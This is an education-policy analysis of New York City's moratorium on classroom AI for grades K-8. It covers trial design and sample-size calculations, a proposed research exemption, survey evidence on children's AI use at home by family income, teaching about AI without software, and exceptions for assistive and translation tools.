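Researchers can't test student-facing AI in the city's younger grades. They might compare New York's test scores with those of districts that allow it, but the city introduced its screen-time limits on the same day as the AI moratorium. If fourth graders read better in 2027, the cause could be less AI, fewer screens or more time with books.

The city's reading scores were also changing before the moratorium. Boston University (2026) cites a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of proficient readers after the city introduced new literacy programs. A researcher could adjust for this trend but would have to guess how long it would have continued.

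Los Angeles is no easier to study. Months before its moratorium, the district had set screen limits by grade, taken devices away from kindergarten and first grade, and stopped students from using YouTube on their own (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

Another problem is that pupils in districts without a ban may hardly use AI. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.1 SD for pupils who use it properly, and a quarter do. The district's average would rise by 0.025 SD, too little to distinguish from other differences between the two school systems. Some pupils under a ban will also still find AI on their school devices, as they did for months through Google Search.

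Comparing the city's eighth graders with its ninth graders wouldn't help, because they take different courses and tests, and most ninth graders use hardly any AI in class either.

The city could learn much more from how it ends the moratorium. Suppose officials decide to readmit a reading tutor in the fall of 2027 and 60 schools want it. They could use a lottery to give the tutor to 30 schools that year and the other 30 a year later. The screen limits and reading programs would be the same in both groups, so they couldn't explain a difference in scores. If the city readmitted the tutor to every school at once, it would have no comparison group.

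### Trials in other places

On 27 November 2026, the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for trials in schools, announced three randomized trials of AI that students use directly. It plans to run them in the spring and summer of 2027.

| Research team | Pupils and subject | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9 math | Six weeks of homework with Gemini's Guided Learning, or with the usual support | In class | Up to 51 |
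| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 science | A revision session with guided AI, standard AI or no AI | Without AI, one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9 biology | Lessons with or without AI tools | About three weeks later | Up to 20 |

Pupils in Year 9 are 13 or 14, the same age as American eighth graders, so two of the three trials will study AI with pupils of an age that New York's moratorium covers. New York considers eighth graders too young for AI, while England treats children of that age as ordinary secondary pupils. This is partly because the two countries divide their schools differently. English children start secondary school at 11 and are in their third year there by Year 9.

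The Leeds trial may be the most useful to New York because it will also test whether pupils can tell when to hand a task to AI. People who argue for waiting assume that younger pupils are bad at this. The results would be even more useful if somebody gave the same test to 16-year-olds.

But none of the English trials includes primary schools. Boston University is designing a randomized trial that could fill part of that gap. It will test Amira, the reading tutor that New York City dropped. Amira's maker won the trial in a competition with 32 entrants. Ola Ozernov-Palchik, who directs the university's program, estimates that fewer than 10% of the AI tools in classrooms have been independently validated. If the Boston team finds that Amira works, New York officials will have evidence about a product they removed, though from schools with different pupils and teachers.

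The timing is also poor because New York's technology coalition must deliver its recommendations in April 2027, when the English trials will have barely begun. The city will have to make any decision about the following school year without the trials' results.

### Why the high-school pilots can't settle it

The city's own new evidence will come mainly from its five high-school pilots. As the city has set them up, the pilots alone can't show whether the tools improve student outcomes, though Erin Mote of InnovateEDU told K-12 Dive that she expects them to explore that question.

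New York City Public Schools lets any high school apply and reviews each application. A school that applies for a writing tool probably has a principal who cares about writing, an English department willing to experiment, and enough working laptops. Its students might well improve more than students elsewhere even without the tool. If the city compares pilot schools with the rest, it will measure the combined effect of the tool and the school's enthusiasm. Comparing the same students in September and June would not isolate the tool's effect either.

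Matching each pilot school with a similar one can account only for recorded differences. The city has every school's test scores and poverty rate, but no measure of how much the English teachers wanted to be in the pilot.

A lottery among applicants would solve this problem, since every school in it would have wanted the tool. The limit of five classes per school would also allow a second lottery within schools. If a school has ten suitable classes, the city could pick five at random and compare them with the other five, which share the same building and principal. Officials are still developing what they call a "limited evaluation plan", but a lottery has to happen before classes start using the tools, so it is too late for any class that has already started.

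Even a perfect high-school trial would not show whether to extend the K-8 moratorium. If a tenth grader learns to argue better with Quill, that is weak evidence about how AI would affect a second grader learning to read. Under the proposal, the evidence would come from high schools, but the most disputed question is about K-8.

### How many schools a trial needs

Researchers often have to assign whole schools, rather than individual pupils, to each group in a trial, because teachers share materials and pupils talk to each other. These trials have to be much larger because pupils at the same school share teachers and neighborhoods, and so resemble one another. Adding a pupil from a school already in the trial therefore provides less information than adding one from a new school.

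The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. A value of 0.15, which is plausible for test scores, means that 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools and 85% lies between pupils within them. Earlier test scores help, because they let researchers predict much of this variation and subtract it. Suppose that they explain 70% of the differences between schools and 50% of the differences between pupils, and that each school contributes 100 pupils. The variation that remains is then

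0.15 × 0.30 + (0.85 × 0.50) ÷ 100 = 0.045 + 0.00425 = 0.04925.

With half the schools in each group, the number of schools needed is roughly

4 × 7.84 × 0.04925 ÷ (effect size)².

The figure 7.84 comes from two conventions. Researchers accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, which is called power.

| Effect to detect | Schools | Pupils | A result of about this size |
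|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 SD | About 27, with a correction for small samples | 2,700 | Gemini in Sierra Leone |
| 0.10 SD | About 155 | 15,500 | The Goblins math tutor in Arizona |
| 0.07 SD | About 315 | 31,500 | Khan Academy with Khanmigo in Tennessee |

To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs four times as many schools. Adding more pupils per school hardly helps, because almost all the remaining variation lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school, the middle row would fall only from about 155 schools to 148. Adjusting for earlier scores helps much more, since detecting 0.10 SD without them would take about 500 schools. Detecting the 0.024 SD effect that Wang and colleagues projected for Tutor CoPilot would take about 2,700 schools, so a trial of this kind is unlikely to confirm it.

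Based on these numbers, a modest trial can probably detect a large benefit or a serious harm but will probably miss the small gains that school software usually produces. If Verian assigned whole schools under the same assumptions, a trial in its 51 schools could reliably detect an effect of just under 0.2 SD. New York's high-school pilots can include up to 50,000 students, which is plenty for a better trial. But testing all five tools this way would take 775 schools, so the city would do better to test one or two properly.

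Oreopoulos and Low were able to use just 18 schools because they assigned grades within each school instead, which gave them 53 groups to compare. A treated sixth grade and an untreated seventh grade in the same building share a principal, a neighborhood and most school rules, so comparing them removes much of the variation between schools that makes the numbers in the table so large.

They also had a math score for every pupil at the start and end of each term. This came to 6,902 observations over five terms, and one pupil could count several times. Repeated scores from one child are less informative than scores from different children, but they still reduce noise.

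The method had drawbacks. By chance, the draw put Khanmigo in more of the higher grades. The researchers also had to exclude one school where staff moved pupils between grades in violation of the assignment, and another that couldn't staff its remedial program. The main effect of 0.06 SD was only marginally significant. This implies that the trial could reliably detect effects of about 0.1 SD or larger, which is impressive for 18 schools.

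This cheaper design requires a school to use AI in one grade and not in another. A K-8 ban forbids that, so New York could use the design only with an exemption. The exemption could be small. In the largest term, about 800 of the Tennessee pupils whose scores the researchers analyzed were in grades assigned to Khanmigo. New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, or about 750 for each pupil who would use the tool in a trial of that size.

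### A draft research exemption

The city could add an exemption by changing its policy, while the state bill would need an amendment. A short clause might read: "A school may use artificial intelligence below ninth grade in a study approved by the commissioner, for the length of that study only." The conditions would matter more than the clause:

1. **Consent.** A parent agrees in writing before the researchers draw the groups, and the child can refuse or stop at any time. Those who say no get the ordinary lesson.
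2. **Ethics review.** A board outside the school system and the company approves the plan, including what data the tool collects and what lessons pupils would miss.
3. **Independent funding.** The company doesn't pay the researchers, choose the tests or see the report early enough to change it.
4. **A stopping rule.** Before the trial begins, the researchers set the size of loss that would end it. Someone independent checks an unassisted test after the first term.
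5. **Published results.** The researchers register their plan in advance and publish the outcome within a year of the last test, whatever it is. The company can't block publication.

Requiring written consent will shrink the sample, and the families who return forms may differ from those who don't. The comparison is still fair if families consent before random assignment, because both groups then consist of willing families. But including only willing families limits how far the result applies to everyone else.

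Ethics review is already normal for good trials. The University of Toronto's board approved the Khanmigo study, and Stanford's approved the one on Tutor CoPilot. Independent funding is harder to arrange. Because of the city's rule against free software, a trial would have to buy its licenses or get permission to borrow them. Researchers also need some help from the company, because only it can supply records of what pupils typed. Khan Academy gave the Tennessee team data and advice but did not pay for the study, which seems a reasonable limit on a company's involvement.

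A stopping rule can catch only large harms early. In a trial as big as Tennessee's, a loss of 0.2 SD, which is what a plain chatbot caused in the Turkish high school, would probably be visible after one term, but a loss of 0.03 SD would not. The threshold also has to be strict, because a researcher who checks often enough will eventually see an alarming result by chance.

### Vendors, test subjects and fast-changing tools

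Campaigners have good reason to fear that vendors would use an exemption as a loophole. A company could call any rollout a study, put its product in 200 schools and publish a promotional report. To prevent this, the clause should also require a randomly chosen comparison group, a test taken without the tool and a limit on the number of pupils. Schools should switch the tool off when the trial ends, even if teachers like it, and keep it off until officials have read the results. During the trial, companies shouldn't be able to advertise that New York schools use their product.

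These rules would be far stricter than those for the city's high-school pilots, which have no published comparison group or stopping rule. They would probably deter most vendors, but losing a company that withdraws because it can't control the findings would matter little. Even under these rules, trials would tend to involve companies that are ready and eager for them, as the Boston competition shows, so the education authority should choose which kinds of tools to test instead of waiting for applications.

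The objection that children shouldn't be test subjects is harder to answer in elementary and middle school than in high school. Defenders of a high school trial can say that students already use AI in class without anyone measuring the effects. They can't say this under a K-8 ban, where the alternative to a trial is no classroom AI. A trial would expose some children to a risk that the ban would otherwise spare them.

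That can still be justified if the risk is small and the possible benefit is one the child needs. A struggling third grader who reads aloud to an AI tutor for 20 minutes, beside a teacher, risks some wasted time and a few wrong corrections. Giving fourth graders a chatbot that writes their paragraphs, to measure how much less they learn, would be much harder to defend. Nobody should run that trial, and a school doesn't need its results to keep such a chatbot out. The evidence on young children will therefore always include more studies of carefully designed tools than of carelessly designed ones.

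Some opponents would keep AI out of elementary school even if an AI tutor raised scores, because they value time with teachers more. They don't need a research exemption. People who support a ban only until better evidence arrives must either accept an exemption or say which district's children will take part in the studies instead.

AI tools also change faster than researchers can finish trials of them. Khan Academy changed Khanmigo midway through the second year of the Tennessee study and redesigned it after the trial. By the time a school board reads even a careful two-year study, the product tested may no longer exist.

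Researchers can reduce the problem by recording every version, asking the company to postpone major changes, and running shorter trials. For example, another team could repeat the one-lesson NUMI experiment with a newer model within months. A district could also try a new tool each year in the same group of volunteer schools, using the same tests.

Some findings also remain valid after the software changes. A better model will make fewer mistakes in algebra, but it won't by itself get a shy sixth grader to ask for help, which was the main problem in Tennessee. If trials went out of date too quickly to be useful, evidence of harm would be as useless as evidence of benefit, and supporters of a ban could no longer cite the Turkish exam scores.

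## Use at home and unequal access

A classroom ban doesn't stop children from using AI at home. Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise thinks this will widen the gap between rich and poor. He told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI anyway, and that poor children "will be the ones who will suffer".

The objection about unequal access at home counts against a K-8 ban only if four things are true: children use AI outside school, richer families guide that use better, guided use teaches something valuable, and schools can supply the guidance that poorer children miss. There is good evidence only for the first, and only for children aged about nine and older.

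### What children do outside school

Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presents the results, released by the nonprofit in October, of a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The share rose from 36% at age 9 to 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. About a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least once a week.

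Common Sense Media's March survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), used a broader definition of AI use that included the AI summaries in search results. It found that 81% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used AI and 58% had used a chatbot. Of those who had used AI, 39% got help with schoolwork from it at least weekly, which is nearly a third of all children that age. British figures are similar. In a May 2026 survey by Internet Matters, an online-safety organization, 71% of children had used a chatbot.

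Neither American survey included anyone under nine, so there is little evidence about AI use at home from kindergarten through third grade. Those grades are nearly half of the ones a K-8 ban covers, and they are when children learn to read.

Some of this use also happens on school equipment. Of the 9- to 12-year-olds in the March survey who used AI, 64% used it on their own device and 47% on a school computer or tablet. Illingworth (2026), in *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, argues that a ban removes the version of the tool that teachers can see and leaves the child with the phone. But teachers may not see what children do on school laptops either. When the March survey asked what adults might not know about AI, one child answered, "They don't know that I use it in school often." A ban enforced with a working filter would also stop this unsupervised use on school devices.

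### Differences by family income

American children's access to AI doesn't seem to depend much on money. In the March survey, Common Sense Media found similar rates of use at every level of household income. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found less use in low-income homes, but its internet browsing records cover whole households and can't separate children's use from their parents'. Results may differ in other countries. Ara's *PISA in Spain* reports that the most disadvantaged 15-year-olds had less access to technology and AI.

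The difference by income is clearer in how heavily teenagers rely on chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* draws on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025. One in five teenagers in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more.

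Poorer teenagers already have AI and rely on it more than richer ones do, which is almost the opposite of what Brizard fears. Perhaps they use it more because they have no tutor and nobody at home who can help with algebra. Most of them are old enough for high school, so the figures are weak evidence about fourth graders. But if younger children follow the same pattern, poor children are more likely to suffer from too much unguided use than from too little access.

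Children who struggle to focus on assignments also use AI more. In the March survey, 56% of AI users who had this difficulty used it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other AI users. Some of them may be getting explanations they need, but Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use it in ways that offload critical thinking.

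Evidence that richer parents give better guidance is thin, and the two relevant surveys had conflicting results. Pew's survey of the teenagers' parents, *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), found that 56% of higher-income parents had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% of parents earning less than $30,000. Common Sense Media instead asked children whether a parent had talked with them about using AI safely. Sixty percent of children in households under $50,000 said yes, compared with 50% in households of $100,000 or more.

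The two surveys used different questions and covered different ages, so both results could be right. Richer parents may talk more about chatbots overall but less about safety, or they may remember conversations their children have forgotten. Neither survey recorded what the parents said. A parent who sits beside a child and checks an answer gives better guidance than one who says "don't cheat", but both would count as having talked to their child.

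Parents don't seem to give much guidance. According to research by Liu, Wang and Yip cited in *What Parents Can See* (2026), only about a fifth had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months. Many don't know their child uses AI. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought their teenager did. Well-off parents are more likely to use AI at work and may therefore be better at explaining it, but nobody has yet shown that they explain it often enough to create a gap in what children know.

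### What the guidance is worth

Some rich families are paying for AI in the early grades. Alpha School, a private network with a campus a few blocks from New York's City Hall, fits academic lessons into two hours a day of AI tutoring and charges close to $65,000 a year. Gioino (2026) writes in *Mamdani to New York City kids* that Alpha claims its students rank in the top 1 to 2% nationally but doesn't have to report results to the state. Students whose parents can pay that much would probably do well at most schools. The fee shows that some parents believe in AI tutoring, but it isn't evidence that public-school children are missing something that works.

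The industry's main demand is compulsory computer science and AI education in every American high school. More than 250 chief executives, including the heads of Microsoft and IBM, signed an open letter calling for it, arguing that universal teaching prevents a skills gap. A school system could meet this demand in full and still keep AI out of K-8 classrooms.

Among 15-year-olds, higher-performing students tend to be those who don't use AI, according to OECD's *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026). Strong students may need less help, so this doesn't show that AI lowered anyone's scores. But it weakens the argument that children who start using AI late fall behind in schoolwork.

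Guidance on when to trust the software is the most likely to stay useful. In the March survey, only 35% of children knew that AI can't tell true statements from false ones, and 42% believed it can. The question was rather crude, since current chatbots often do recognize a false statement. Still, a child who thinks a chatbot can tell what is true has no reason to check its answers. Experience doesn't seem to correct this belief. Daily users were more likely to think they knew a lot about AI, but among all the children who thought so, only 37% got the question right.

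### Whether schools would narrow the gap

If guidance matters and richer children get more of it at home, giving every pupil the same AI tool in school would not necessarily help poorer children catch up. For example, suppose guided use at home raises richer children's scores by 0.10 standard deviations and poorer children's by 0.02, leaving a gap of 0.08. The table shows how three kinds of school tool would affect that gap. All the numbers are invented.

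| Who benefits from the school tool | Richer children gain | Poorer children gain | Gap afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Mostly children without help at home | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mostly children who are already ahead | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Brizard's argument depends on the second row. The trials with younger pupils give more reason to expect the result in the third row, since stronger pupils gained most in Sierra Leone and the weakest readers were the least likely to open the American reading platform. The Sutton Trust, an English charity concerned with social mobility, cites a review of educational technology that found clear benefits but also that it could be a "gap-widener". A school could still get the result in the second row by giving struggling pupils extra time with a good tutor and an adult beside them, but that would be a targeted program,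 which is very different from general access to AI.

Schools also differ in the guidance they can offer. In England, 45% of private-school teachers had formal training in AI in 2025, compared with 21% of state-school teachers (Latham and Montacute, *Artificial advantage?*, 2025). International PISA results in the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* show that well-off 15-year-olds more often reported opportunities to learn to engage critically with AI than poorer students did, and the OECD warned of a possible new divide. If a city lifted its ban and left each school to manage AI, the schools with trained staff would probably manage it best, and those schools tend not to have the poorest pupils.

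Illingworth opposes the bans but concedes that they apply to everyone, while every other approach depends on a child's teacher, on confident parents and on whether the family can afford the paid version of a tool. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that she would rather have schools or communities set their own policies than one rule for a district as large as New York's. Local policies would better suit communities with different values, but they would give up the equal treatment that a ban provides.

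Children's use of AI at home doesn't oblige schools to adopt it. Common Sense Media found that a typical child aged 9 to 12 spends about five hours a day on screens for entertainment, and few people would take that as a reason to show more YouTube in class. Chatbot use at home could equally be a reason to have children write by hand at school. Schools can also limit the effect of home use on learning without supervising it. If a fifth-grade teacher has pupils draft their essays in class, a chatbot at home can't write the drafts for them, regardless of family income.

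A ban can't teach children to use AI sensibly at home. Illingworth compares it with abstinence-only sex education. In a government-commissioned trial with more than 2,000 American teenagers, four such programs had no effect on whether participants abstained. The comparison is a fair warning against expecting a school rule to change private behavior. But abstinence programs are notorious for leaving out information, while a school that bans chatbots can still teach students about them.

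### Teaching about AI without using it

A teacher can use a pencil and a whiteboard to show third or fourth graders how a chatbot works. For example, the teacher writes "The dog chased the ...", each pupil secretly writes down the next word, and the class counts the answers and picks the most popular one. Similarly, a language model learns from a huge amount of text which words are likely to come next. The teacher then writes "The capital of Australia is ..." and many of the children put Sydney. The capital is Canberra, so the class has produced a confident sentence that is wrong, and the pupils can see how it happened.

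Younger children can pretend to train a computer. The teacher shows them ten photographs in which every dog is on grass and every cat is on a sofa, then asks what rule a computer might learn. The next picture shows a cat on a lawn, and a computer that had learned "grass means dog" would call it a dog. Children of six or seven can follow this, and it explains bias in software better than a definition would.

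By sixth grade, pupils could check a printed biography written by a chatbot against a library book and mark the errors. In eighth grade, they might read a conversation in which a companion chatbot tells the user it missed them, and discuss why a company would design it to say that. That lesson would cover emotional risks that New York City's published list of high-school topics doesn't name.

The city's rules allow all of this but don't require it, and the state bill would also allow it if the teacher printed everything beforehand. New York City Public Schools lists AI literacy modules only for high school, and Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, noted that the announcement described none for younger pupils. Hidalgo adds that the moratorium doesn't affect Computer Science for All, the city's program for teaching computing, although the announcement didn't clearly mention it. Coding and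 robotics are also exempt from the screen-time limits. A middle school with a keen computing teacher can therefore teach eleven-year-olds how AI works while a nearby school teaches them nothing about it.

 

The city has no good reason to leave younger pupils without lessons on AI. By age 13, nearly three-quarters of American children have used a chatbot, so lessons that begin in ninth grade come after most pupils have formed their habits. New York could follow Denmark and start in fourth grade, with one or two 45-minute lessons a year and no software.

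Even after such lessons, a child who understands that a chatbot guesses can still copy from it when homework is due. None of the trials discussed so far tested whether lessons without AI change what children do at home. The evidence for supervised use has the same gap, though, and supervised use costs more and carries more risk.

### Pupils who need the tool to take part

Some children can't take part in a lesson without a program that reads aloud, takes dictation or translates. New York City's exception works best for pupils whose disability plans already name such a tool. The city's public schools leave the decision about assistive technology to the team that writes each child's plan.

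A child without a plan has to get one first, which takes a referral, a parent's consent, an evaluation and a meeting. Federal rules generally give schools 60 days after consent to finish the evaluation, so a pupil referred in October could wait until after the winter break for the tool. Parents who know the system or can pay for a private evaluation can get a plan more easily. An exception that depends on a plan can therefore favor richer families, which is another form of the problem Brizard raised.

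Even a pupil with a plan may still lose access to a read-aloud program. If everyone in the class could use it last year, nobody had a reason to write it into one child's plan. Once the school switches the program off, the team may have to meet again to add it. Someone then has to turn the feature back on for that pupil's account alone, or buy a single license for a product the city has dropped. In first grade, where the city allows no individual screen time, the pupil may also be the only one in the room with a tablet.

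English learners can't get a special-education plan just because they are still learning English. The city promises them "necessary tools" and acknowledges that some technology, including tools that help pupils communicate, gives important support "outside of mandates". This wording covers a child without a plan, but a newcomer has no team to decide what is necessary. The decision probably falls to a teacher or principal, and a cautious one may refuse a translation app for fear of breaking the moratorium.

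Translation can also be overused. In an English lesson, a fifth grader who translates every sentence offloads much of the practice the lesson is meant to provide. In science, the same child may need the translation to learn what evaporation is. The purpose of the lesson is a better guide to when translation is appropriate than the child's legal status.

The city's policy gives no figure for how many pupils rely on such tools without a plan, so readers can't tell how many children the exceptions miss. Officials could find out by asking schools to report requests and refusals. They could also publish a short list of approved programs for translation, dictation and reading aloud, and let teachers turn one on for a pupil before any evaluation is finished. These programs have narrow uses, so the list wouldn't need to include a general chatbot.
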